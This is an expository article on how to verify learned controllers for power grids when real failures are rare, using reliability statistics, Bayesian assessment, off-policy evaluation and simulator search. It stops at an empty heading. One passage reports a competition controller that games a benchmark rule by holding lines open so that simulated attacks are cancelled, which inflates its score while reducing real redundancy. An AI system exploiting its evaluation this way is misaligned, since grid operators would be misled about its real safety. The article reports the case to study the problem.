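# Verifying learned controllers for power grids and other critical infrastructure when failures are rare and unobserved

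## Learned controllers in power grids and the missing record of failures

A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, trained to turn measurements of a physical system into control actions. In an electricity grid, the measurements are power flows, voltages and the on-off state of equipment, and the actions include disconnecting a line or raising a generator's output. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an early one to hold voltages within limits on a 14-bus test grid (a bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect) and tried it on tens of thousands of simulated scenarios. Interest has grown since, mainly because grids have become harder to run. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and there are far more possible switching actions than a person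 can work through in the minutes available.

Learned controllers for power grids are hard to verify because the failures that matter most rarely happen. Operators work hard to prevent large blackouts, so the archives contain very few of the cases testers most want. An engineer testing an image classifier can check each output against ground truth in the form of a trusted label, but for a grid near collapse there is seldom a trusted record of what happened or what the right action was.

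### What grid operators control

The transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to substations, where local distribution networks take over. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), the companies that run the grid, called transmission system operators, must keep three things within limits at all times: the current in each line, the voltage, and the balance between generation and demand. The heat in a line grows with the square of the current, and a hot line expands and sags until electricity jumps to the ground or to an object beneath it. Voltage must stay between 90% and 110% of its nominal value, written as 0.9 to 1.1 per unit (pu). Operators gauge the balance by the grid's frequency, which is nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America and falls when generation runs short. A deviation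 of about 2 hertz would probably bring down the whole grid.

Power spreads over every available route in a grid, with more of it taking the routes of lower resistance, so an operator cannot send it from a chosen generator down a chosen line. To change the flow on a line, the operator has to change the routes or change what enters and leaves the network. The cheapest option is to change the topology, the pattern of connections, by switching a line in or out or splitting a substation into two separate electrical nodes. The next option is redispatch, ordering some generators to produce more and others less, which costs money. Disconnecting customers is the last resort. Voltage needs separate remedies because it depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work.

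Suppose a town draws 240 megawatts through three identical lines, each rated for 100. Each line carries 80 megawatts. If lightning disables one, the other two carry 120 each, which is above their rating. Unless somebody acts within minutes, protective equipment disconnects one of them. The last line then has to carry all 240 megawatts and is disconnected too. This sequence, called a cascade, turns one fault into a blackout even though every line was within its rating when the lightning struck.

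N-1 security is the standard defence. The operator runs the grid so that it would stay within its limits after any single contingency, the loss of one component such as a line or a generator. In the example, the three lines may carry a combined maximum of 200 megawatts, because any two must be able to carry the whole load. In a real, meshed grid, the operator has to calculate the effect of each possible loss and recalculate as demand and weather change. The rule deliberately leaves capacity idle, and it does not guarantee that the grid will withstand two losses at once. Cascades also do not always spread through overheated lines. Sagging lines set off the North American blackout of 2003, but excessive voltage drove the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

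### How a policy learns to run a grid

Grid operators conventionally choose generator settings by solving the optimal power flow (OPF) problem, which means finding the cheapest settings that respect the grid's physics and limits. Solvers handle OPF well when the grid's connections are fixed, but the number of combinations grows very quickly when connections can be switched. A learned policy does most of the computing during training, so each decision in service takes milliseconds.

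Engineers can train a learned controller by imitation. They run a slow optimiser, or a rule-based expert program, on thousands of grid states, record the action it picks in each, and fit a network to reproduce those choices. The network is fast, but it also learns the original program's errors, and nothing guarantees its behaviour in states unlike those in the training data.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, without a teacher. The policy acts, the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. On a real grid, errors would cause blackouts, so training has to take place in a simulator.

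The usual simulator is Grid2Op, an open-source program from RTE, the French transmission operator. Since 2019, RTE and its partners have used it to run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). At each five-minute step the controller receives the state of the grid and chooses an action, and the simulator solves the power-flow equations to find the next state. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, whose test set held 24 separate weeks of 2,016 steps each. An episode ended early if any substation lost supply. Survival time, the number of steps before a blackout, is therefore the natural measure. The organisers scaled their scores around it, giving −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that does nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for also cutting costs.

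Line overloads usually end an episode. In the 2026 edition, a line disconnects if it stays above its rating for more than three consecutive steps, or immediately if it exceeds twice its rating, and its power then shifts to neighbouring lines. Because the danger builds with loading, many controllers act only when a line nears its limit. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) built one such controller in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*. On a 36-substation grid with 66,978 possible actions, it achieved 94.6% of the reward of a program that exhaustively simulated candidate actions one step ahead. It took under a millisecond per step, compared with 184 milliseconds for the exhaustive search.

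A controller that does nothing can keep a grid running for a while, so it is a useful baseline. Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025), in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, ran validation episodes of up to 8,064 steps on a 14-substation grid. The passive baseline kept the grid running for 998 steps on average. Their learning agents kept it running for 1,985 steps without an expert's demonstrations to start from, and 5,667 with the demonstrations but without a separate refinement of the reward. Most successful competition entries similarly combine imitation of an expert with reinforcement learning. The Huawei team, second on one track in 2020, began with an expert program that scored 40 to 45, trained a network to imitate it (about 40), then used reinforcement learning to raise the network's score to nearly 50.

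Learning has not won the competitions outright. On each 2020 track, all ten of the best teams simulated candidate actions before choosing one, and Marot and colleagues wrote that the teams "did not totally trust RL only decisions". *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with no learned decision rule that completed 189 of 208 final test weeks on a 118-bus grid. Earlier versions included learned parts, but a policy that picked actions directly performed worse after training than before it.

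### Three ways in which ground truth is missing

Sometimes the dangerous event has never occurred. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where cheap land has attracted so many solar parks that generation now dominates where demand used to, creating new flow patterns for operators to manage. Records from before the solar parks were built cannot contain a failure under those patterns. Waiting for one would not help much either, because too many different failures are possible. The 118-bus competition grid has 186 lines, so there are 186 ways to lose one line, 17,205 ways to lose two and more than a million ways to lose three, and each loss could happen at any hour and any level of demand.

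In other cases the event did occur, but nobody observed what a different action would have done. Investigators can reconstruct the flows that led to the 2003 blackout, but they cannot observe what would have happened if operators had disconnected some customers an hour earlier. The same gap exists on ordinary days. When a dispatcher orders redispatch because a line is approaching its limit and the line holds, the dispatcher cannot tell from the log whether it would have held anyway. This is the gap that a simulator fills best, because an engineer can replay the same hour with another action, although the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

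The hardest case is when experts have the facts and still cannot say which action was right. Viebahn and colleagues work with five objectives, including low line loading after a contingency, few switching operations and few split substations. The plan that relieves the lines most may also require the most switching, and experts cannot determine by measurement how much extra switching the relief is worth. Exact computation does not remove this difficulty. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) presents a method that solves full-day planning completely under a simplified linear model of the grid. It produces a set of Pareto-optimal plans, which nobody can improve on one objective without losing on another.

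Even with a single objective, the best action may be too hard to find. The grid in the 2020 competition had more than 70,000 discrete actions available at each step, and Marot and colleagues judged it "almost impossible" to identify the optimal response. On one track, nine of the 24 weeks went unfinished, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high. It is unclear whether a better controller could have finished them, so a blackout in such a week is ambiguous evidence against the controller in use.

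### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means showing that a controller meets its specification within a stated model. A specification is a precise statement of what must hold, such as "no line carries more than its rated current". Validation means showing that the specification and the model fit the real system and its purpose. A correct proof about the wrong model therefore achieves verification but not validation.

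Krame Kadurha and colleagues report that their controller avoids most simulated attacks by using a rule of the benchmark. In the 2026 competition, a simulated opponent disconnects lines without warning in each of three regions, but its attempt in a region is cancelled if any attackable line there is already out of service. When loading permits, the controller therefore deliberately holds one such line open in each region. Across 764 local test runs, it suffered 62 attacks and completed 706 runs. With this mechanism switched off, it suffered 2,378 attacks and completed 679 runs.

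This is a real improvement by the benchmark's specification, which is to survive the week at low cost. But lightning doesn't follow the opponent's rule, so a real grid run this way would face the usual faults with three fewer lines to absorb them. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also warn that an attacker free to pick another target could exploit the lost redundancy. Most of the controller's performance does not depend on the trick, since it had 679 completions without it. Finding the problem required knowing how the opponent worked and how real outages differ from its attacks, because the scores alone could not reveal it.

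The simulator's omissions raise the same issue less obviously. In the 2020 challenge design described by Kelly and colleagues, the environment handled voltage and the balance of generation and demand, and it left out protection equipment that acts within milliseconds. A high survival score in that environment is therefore evidence about overloads but hardly about voltage collapse.

### Learned control in real control rooms

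Control rooms have moved much more slowly than the competitions. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes transmission operators' use of topology control, learned or otherwise, as "minimal". Viebahn and colleagues document a tool in use at TenneT, the Dutch operator, that only gives advice. On the evening before each business day, it shows operators switching plans for nine substations and the loading each would produce, and a person chooses. The plans come from optimisation, not a learned policy. The simple ones often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. Even so, the first deployment offered a fixed shortlist, revised perhaps monthly, because the computation was slow and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they will apply it.

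The evidence for automatic action is thinner. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in June 2026 that an agent trained by reinforcement learning had ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operation of five lines in Xinchang County to deal with a surge of solar power (*State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation*, 2026). This was a pilot on a distribution grid with lines at 10 and 35 kilovolts, where a mistake would cut power to a district at most. Xinhua described a single successful afternoon and did not explain how the company had tested the agent, how often it had acted, or whether a dispatcher could overrule it. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) treats human oversight as a legal requirement for European transmission grids under the EU's AI Act, and Marot and colleagues also designed their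 competition with an assistant for operators in mind.

Water networks, gas networks and large cooling plants share much of the problem. Physical laws govern their flows, their equipment has hard limits, operators cannot provoke dangerous failures to learn from them, and serious accidents are too few to fill a test set. The main difference is that their operators usually have more time. Reservoirs hold water, pipelines hold compressed gas, and a cooled building warms gradually, so an operator often has minutes or hours to notice and reverse a bad action. A grid must balance at every instant, and a cascade can spread faster than operators can respond. Valves and pumps also give more direct control over where water or gas goes than grid operators have over power. A cooling plant usually serves a single site, which limits the damage from a failure and makes careful trials on the real equipment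 possible. Marot and colleagues pointed to the recommender system for cooling Google's data centres as a model for what grid operators might one day use, but a good record there would provide little evidence about cascades.

Researchers propose five main ways to check a learned controller when the record of failures is missing. Some would use held-out evaluation, the approach most familiar from machine learning, which scores the controller on data kept out of its training, and then build up a record of good service. Others would search a simulator for failures, drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and then reweighting the results to estimate the true probability of failure. Advocates of formal proof want a certified bound, which is a proved limit on how bad the controller's output can be over a range of inputs. Others look to meteorology, where forecasters already test learned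 weather models on extremes that were absent from the training data. Some engineers would rely on a runtime shield, a separate check that blocks or replaces a dangerous action before it reaches the grid.

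## Judging a controller by held-out data and its operating record

The most direct way to judge a learned controller is to test it on real data, put it into service and count its failures. A year of service exposes the controller to the real grid's ageing relays and badly placed trees, including those nobody thought to put in a simulator. In that sense, real data have no modelling error. The method also needs no access to the controller's internals, since an engineer can count the failures of a neural network in the same way as those of a ten-line rule.

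Other branches of engineering earn trust this way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, are sceptical about how much testing can establish, but they grant that operating statistics show some products to be extremely reliable. Their example is the Bell telephone switches in the US, which reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They also describe how designers outside software build trust by changing a proven design gradually and leaving each version in use long enough to gather its own record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that industrial standards such as IEC 61508 accept "proven in use" arguments of this kind.

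For a grid controller, held-out data is weaker evidence than an operating record. The two are nearly equivalent for an image classifier, because its output has no effect on the next image, but a grid controller's actions change the measurements it receives next. Once it opens a line, the flows recorded for the following five minutes no longer apply. The evaluator has to compute new ones, which introduces modelling error that only operation on the real grid avoids. The organisers of the L2RPN competitions kept their test weeks out of training, but they used the Grid2Op simulator to calculate what happened in those weeks, so the results were still subject to this error.

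### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a controller fails in any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and the limit is about 3/n.

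If a controller handles 20 grid emergencies without failing, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 13.9%, so a tester cannot rule out that it fails in about one emergency in seven. Had a controller completed all 24 weeks of the 2020 competition, the limit would have been 11.7% per week. The same formula applies to networks that solve optimal power flow and showed no violations in testing, although their much larger test sets give lower limits.

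For a controller in continuous service, the evidence is measured in years of operation instead of number of trials. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of T years without one is e^(−λT). A target of one failure per 100 years means λ = 0.01. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller meets this target requires e^(−0.01T) = 0.05, or about 300 years without a failure. Thirty grids could accumulate those years in a decade if they all ran the same controller under similar conditions. But engineers train a controller for a particular network, and no two national grids are alike. Makers of self-driving cars can gather operating evidence much more easily because they can run fleets of near-identical vehicles. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by the time Zhao and colleagues wrote.

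The 95% means that a controller worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. As Zhao and colleagues explain, it is not the probability that the controller meets its target.

### Why a year does not contain 105,120 trials

Counting each decision as a trial does not shorten the operating record needed to verify a controller. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. Using that figure as n lowers the limit to about 0.003% per decision, but a controller that failed at that rate would fail about three times a year. Dividing the year into more decisions increases the trials and the occasions to fail in the same proportion, so meeting the target of one failure per 100 years still takes about 31.5 million decisions without a failure, or 300 years of operation.

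That result assumes the decisions are independent, and they are not. The grid at 14:05 has the same weather, the same lines out for maintenance and nearly the same demand as at 14:00. Whether a controller handled the first state well or misjudged it, it will probably do the same with the second. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects reasons to expect software failures to cluster. The inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together, and a system's operating conditions can drift into that region and stay there for a while. An early failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make later failures more likely.

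The n in the formula should count the separate occasions when the dangerous conditions arose. If a controller is weak only in severe cold with a major line already out, a year of service might contain one such evening. The other hundred thousand decisions that year are good evidence about ordinary days, but for the dangerous conditions n is 1, and the formula gives an upper limit of 95%. With ten such evenings, the limit falls to 26%. A mild year may contain none, and a record-breaking cold spell may be missing from every year in the archive.

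### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 used this kind of arithmetic to argue generally that proving very high reliability by testing is infeasible. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing until the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the system's reliability.

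Programmers usually fix faults as they find them, so testers can try to predict a program's future failure rate from its past improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell steadily as its bugs were removed. On the fitted trend, the program would have met the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

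They made an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently, which matters for grids. The expected test time is RKt/P, where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in real use, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the permitted probability of failure. If R is a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs the full million years, but one that receives a single input a day needs only 1.3 years. A grid controller with a five-minute step would need about 380 years to meet the aviation target. For the far milder target of one failure per 100 years, the 31.5 million decisions would take about 37 days on one computer, even without importance sampling. However, a real grid can't be run faster than real time, so those 37 days of testing would have to take place in a simulator, which gives up the main advantage of real data.

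Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. Ten years of grid control without a failure would therefore justify even odds that the next ten years will also be free of failures, and 95% confidence for only about the next six months. A better statistical method would not change this, because a record without failures contains too little information.

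A grid operator's reliability target is modest compared with the ones that prompted these papers. One failure per 100 years is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is a thousand times less strict than the 10⁻⁹ per hour that American regulators set for catastrophic failures in airliners. Butler and Finelli would class the grid target as "moderate" reliability. The difficulty for grids comes more from having few copies in operation. An airliner model with a thousand aircraft in service can accumulate 300 years of flying time in months, while a national grid accumulates only one year of operation per calendar year.

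Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the methods used to build trust in other machines could make up for limited test and operating data on software. An engineer can overload a beam and infer that it is safe under a normal load, because stress on a beam varies smoothly. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, and often no identifiable quantity corresponds to stress. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution. A good development process adds only limited confidence. If a method has produced n products, all successful, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five.

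Learned controllers make stepwise improvement even harder. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so a small change in the training data can cause a large change in behaviour. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that even minor changes to the architecture or function of a driver-assistance system can make earlier evidence unrepresentative. An operator who retrains a controller every year to keep up with new solar parks may never have more than one year of operating record for the version in use.

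### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 1993 argument allowed for observers who start with strong, well-founded beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) tries to use such beliefs carefully. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend one, and with no failures in the data the answer depends heavily on it. Zhao and colleagues, Strigini among them, instead let the assessor state only a confidence θ that the failure probability is at or below an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on that probability that no system could beat. They then search all the priors that fit these statements for the one that gives the least favourable answer.

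For a record without failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to demonstrate. A bad controller hides best there, since it fails barely more often than permitted. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure probability is within p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that a self-driving car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers do. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. An assessor needs 69 million if they start out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if they start out 10% sure.

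We can apply the same formula to a grid. If the target is one failure per 100 years and the engineering goal is one per 10,000, an assessor with 90% prior confidence that the goal has been met needs about 75 failure-free years instead of 300. With 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs about 520. Ten failure-free years are enough only if the assessor was at least 94.5% confident at the start. At that threshold, the ten years would raise confidence by only half a percentage point, so almost all of the assurance would come from the assessor's initial confidence.

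The main dispute is over where that prior confidence should come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, formal verification and the history of similar systems. Their 90% rests mainly on simple safety mechanisms without machine learning, which engineers can check by established means, and much less on the learned driving software. Betschinske and colleagues object that no standard method exists for turning expert knowledge into a prior without adding uncertainty that nobody can measure. Until one exists, they recommend a flat prior, which brings the required testing back to roughly the classical amount. Their caution seems right for a learned grid controller acting alone, because there is no large population of similar controllers with known histories from which to estimate θ. A high prior is easier to justify for a controller behind a simple, verified safety check, but mostly because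 of the check.

CBI is also stricter than the car example suggests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands a system must handle without a failure to justify 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46. The answer is 4,602 with a uniform prior, and 46,861 with the worst prior that agrees with the uniform one on three broad ranges of failure probability. They add that a prior chosen as the worst case for one question may be optimistic for another, so an assessor cannot reuse one pessimistic prior for every question. Under Zhao and colleagues' assumptions, no length of record can support a limit below ε.

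Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor assigns some probability to failures coming in clusters rather than independently, confidence in the controller rises with the first clean trials, peaks and eventually falls. A controller with a tiny, independent chance of failure should eventually fail, while an unreliable one whose failures cluster can run without failure until the bad conditions arrive, so a long enough clean record starts to favour the second explanation. The decline disappears if the assessor allows that the controller might have no faults at all, but confidence still levels off. With a 70% prior chance of no faults and a 10% chance of clustering, it cannot exceed about 87.5%, however long the record. The assumption that a system might have no faults is plausible for a small shutdown circuit in a nuclear plant but hard to defend for a neural network.

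An operating record counts for even less after the grid changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends CBI to an automated vehicle that moves from one operating context to another. In its worked example, the assessor is 90% confident that the new context is no harder than the old one, and the vehicle has already passed 200 scenarios in the new one. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises confidence that the vehicle meets the required limit from 84.4% to 89.9%. More driving in the old context cannot raise it further, because the maximum depends on the prior judgements and the limit itself. Evidence from before a grid gained a cluster of solar parks is limited in much the same way.

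### Estimating a new policy from operators' logs

Grid operators have decades of logs, but the logs record what people did. A utility could run a new controller in the background and compare its proposals with the dispatchers' choices, but it still wouldn't know how the proposals would have turned out. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty for a monitor that can brake a car, since an analyst must reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

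Off-policy evaluation tries to do this statistically, without a simulator. It estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy generated, usually by reweighting. Let μ(a|s) be the probability that the human operators choose action a in state s, and π(a|s) the probability that the new controller does. For a logged sequence of T steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

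w = [π(a₀|s₀)/μ(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T₋₁|s_T₋₁)/μ(a_T₋₁|s_T₋₁)].

The analyst multiplies each sequence's total reward by its weight and averages over the log. Sequences that the new controller would often have produced count for more than those it would have avoided. If the log covers every action the controller might take and every fact the operators acted on, the average is correct in expectation.

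Even then, long sequences are a problem. Suppose the controller always picks one definite action and agrees with the logged choice 99% of the time. A single disagreement gives the whole sequence a weight of zero. If disagreements fall at random, the chance that a day of 288 steps keeps a nonzero weight is about 5.5%, and for a week of 2,016 steps it is less than two in a billion. An archive of thousands of weeks would probably contain none that the analyst could use. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) names this problem and proposes a partial solution, which is to reweight single steps by how often each policy visits their states instead of reweighting whole sequences. This helps with long sequences but cannot supply outcomes for actions that are not in the log.

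Those missing actions are the main problem for grids. If operators never took an action in some state, μ is zero there and the ratio is undefined. Transmission operators seldom change topology today, while many learned controllers are designed to change it often. The better the controller is at finding switching plans that people overlook, the less anyone can learn about it from the logs. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calls lack of overlap a fundamental difficulty, and its experiments used short sequences and policies that overlapped well. Blackouts are a special case of the same gap. If the log contains none, every weight multiplies a history without a blackout, so the estimated blackout rate is zero.

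Operators also act on information that is never logged. For example, 1,000 hours might have identical recorded loadings. In 900 of them the weather is calm, the dispatchers do not intervene, and 1% of the hours end in an overload. In the other 100, a field crew phones to warn of a storm, but the call is not recorded in the data. The dispatchers order redispatch, and 10% of these hours end in an overload, compared with the 30% that would have without it. An analyst comparing actions in the log would conclude that redispatch makes overloads ten times more likely, even though it prevented two-thirds of the overloads that would otherwise have occurred in those 100 hours.

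In statistical terms, the phone call is an unobserved confounder. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2020) shows that an analyst can sometimes correct for one, given a good model of how the hidden factor influences the recorded states and actions. Without such a model, the analyst can only give a range for the controller's performance. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes the tightest range that the data allow for an assumed strength of confounding. A utility could learn from such a range that a controller would probably cut redispatch costs, since costs appear in the log every day, but the range for the blackout rate would be much too wide to use.

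### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than failures, and extreme value theory offers a way to learn from them. The analyst chooses a safety margin, such as the gap between a line's loading and the level at which protection disconnects it, and studies only the occasions when the margin became small. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which a quantity exceeds a high threshold u follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an excess is greater than y is then

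(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The analyst fits σ and ξ to the near misses and reads off the probability of going all the way to failure.

Suppose a line rises above 90% of its rating in 20 separate episodes a year, σ is 2 percentage points, and protection disconnects the line at 110%. If ξ = 0, the chance that an episode reaches 110% is e^(−10), and the line should trip about once in 1,100 years. If ξ = 0.1, it should trip about once in 51 years. A few years of episodes would hardly be enough to distinguish these two values of ξ.

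The method has worked fairly well on roads. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung used near-collisions from a 250,000-kilometre field test to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen, and the estimate agreed reasonably well with crash statistics. Betschinske and colleagues judge the approach very promising because it needs much less driving than counting collisions does. But the results depend on which safety margin is measured. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson got more robust estimates from the distance to the point where a collision becomes inevitable than from the distance to the collision itself. The fitted tail can also be wrong. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), a model built on Waymo's sensor data predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones.

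Extreme value theory suits some quantities in power systems, such as electricity demand minus wind output, which varies smoothly and doesn't change its behaviour abruptly just beyond the largest value on record. *Using extreme value theory for the estimation of risk metrics* (2019) fits a generalised Pareto tail to this quantity to estimate how often it might exceed levels never yet observed.

A cascade is different because it starts at a threshold. Suppose lightning has disabled one of the three 100-megawatt lines that supply the town in the earlier example. If the town draws 199 megawatts, the other two lines carry 99.5 each and every customer keeps power. If it draws 201, they carry 100.5 each, and the whole town loses power unless somebody acts. A 1% increase in load can therefore take the number of customers without power from none to all. A tail fitted to the power lost on earlier days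 can't estimate the chance of this blackout, because the loss was zero on every one of those days.

Studies of cascade models find that larger networks also collapse abruptly. *A Topological Investigation of Phase Transitions of Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2014) identifies a critical loading at which a 118-bus test system loses half of its demand after an attack. It also finds that a higher loading occasionally makes a network more robust, so the distance to the threshold is not always a reliable measure of danger. *Optimizing the robustness of electrical power systems against cascading failures* uses a model in which each failed line's load spreads equally over the surviving lines. The final collapse in this model is always sudden, which makes the system harder to predict from past data. Equal spreading is a crude substitute for power-flow physics, but the three-line example doesn't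 rely on that assumption.

An analyst who knows the threshold can estimate how often the loading will cross it. But on a real grid the threshold moves with every outage and switching action, and a failure may come from a quantity the analyst isn't measuring. Years of line loadings well within limits would have given no warning of a blackout caused by excessive voltage. Many learned controllers also stay idle until a line nears its limit, so the milder near misses show how the grid behaves without the controller. Extrapolating from them leaves out the conditions in which the controller's decisions matter.

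Analysts can extrapolate from actual blackouts with more confidence. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) finds that blackout sizes follow a Pareto law, so very large blackouts are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) extends such a tail past the worst outage on record, which is reasonable because the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet. But people were running the grid during those outages. A new controller changes which states the grid passes through and how close to its limits it runs, so the historical tail describes the risk under the policy that the controller would replace.

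## Searching for failures in a simulator

A simulator can show how a grid would behave under the new controller, which records of past blackouts cannot. An engineer can disconnect any combination of lines, raise demand above any past winter's peak, and see whether the controller prevents a blackout, without risk to customers. If the controller fails, the engineer can replay the scenario with a different action to see whether it would have helped. Because the engineer controls everything that happens in the simulation, no hidden confounder can distort that comparison, and there is no need to extrapolate from near misses.

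Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review methods that test a controller as a black box, without examining how it works inside. They consider this approach often the only feasible one for large, complex systems. They divide the work into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Results from a simulated grid apply to the real one only if the simulator contains the failures that matter.

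### A small grid to test

Suppose the town's three lines are again rated at 100 megawatts each. Evening demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 150 megawatts and a standard deviation of 16. Each line is out of service on 0.37% of evenings, independently of the others. A power plant in the town can supply up to 120 megawatts at short notice, and a learned controller decides when to start it.

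The controller has two faults that the tester doesn't know about. When one line is out and demand exceeds 200 megawatts, it starts the plant too late. When two or more lines are out, which never happened in training, it doesn't start the plant at all.

The single-outage failure requires one line out (probability 0.011) and demand more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean (probability 0.0009), so its probability is about 0.00001 per evening. The double-outage failure can happen at almost any demand, so its probability is about 3 × 0.0037², or 0.00004. Adding these, the controller blacks out the town on about one evening in 20,000, or once in 54 years.

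### Finding any failure

Falsification means finding any disturbance that makes the system violate its specification. In the town, finding a failure by simulating random evenings would take about 20,000 runs on average, so the tester needs a score that shows which evenings came closest to failure. A natural choice is the smallest value of rating minus load across all lines, measured once the controller has had time to act. This score is negative if any line exceeds its rating. The number of customers without power would be a poor score because it stays at zero until a blackout happens, so it can't guide the search toward one.

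Simulated annealing is one simple search method. The program repeatedly makes a random change to the scenario and reruns the simulation. It keeps every change that lowers the score and occasionally one that raises it, so that it doesn't get stuck where every small change raises the score. The search might start from an ordinary evening with all three lines in service and demand at 150 megawatts, so that each line carries 50 and the score is 50. Taking out one line puts 75 megawatts on each of the others and lowers the score to 25. Raising demand to 180 lowers it to 10. Raising demand to 204 puts 102 on each remaining line, the controller starts the plant too late, and the search stops with a score of −2. Different random changes might have taken out a second line and found the double-outage failure instead.

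Guided searches can be much faster than random ones. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a controller to brake a simulated car before an obstacle, on a road with a patch of varying grip. Random search needed 30,298 runs on average to find a failure. Seven of ten random searches needed more than 15,000 runs, the number used in training, so a tester who stopped there would usually have seen no failure. Vardhan and Sztipanovits then trained a second network to predict failures, using data from the later part of the controller's training. Choosing test cases with this network reduced the average to 24 runs, and sampling from a statistical model of the earlier failures reduced it to six.

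Both shortcuts rely on the finished controller failing in situations like those where its earlier versions failed, which is not always a safe assumption. Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that the predictor's performance varied widely, because a policy doesn't improve steadily during reinforcement learning and old failures can become irrelevant.

Falsification also ignores how likely a failure is. It might return an evening with all three lines out, which would happen about once in 54,000 years. An engineer with limited time would rather know about a more likely failure.

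### Finding the most likely failure

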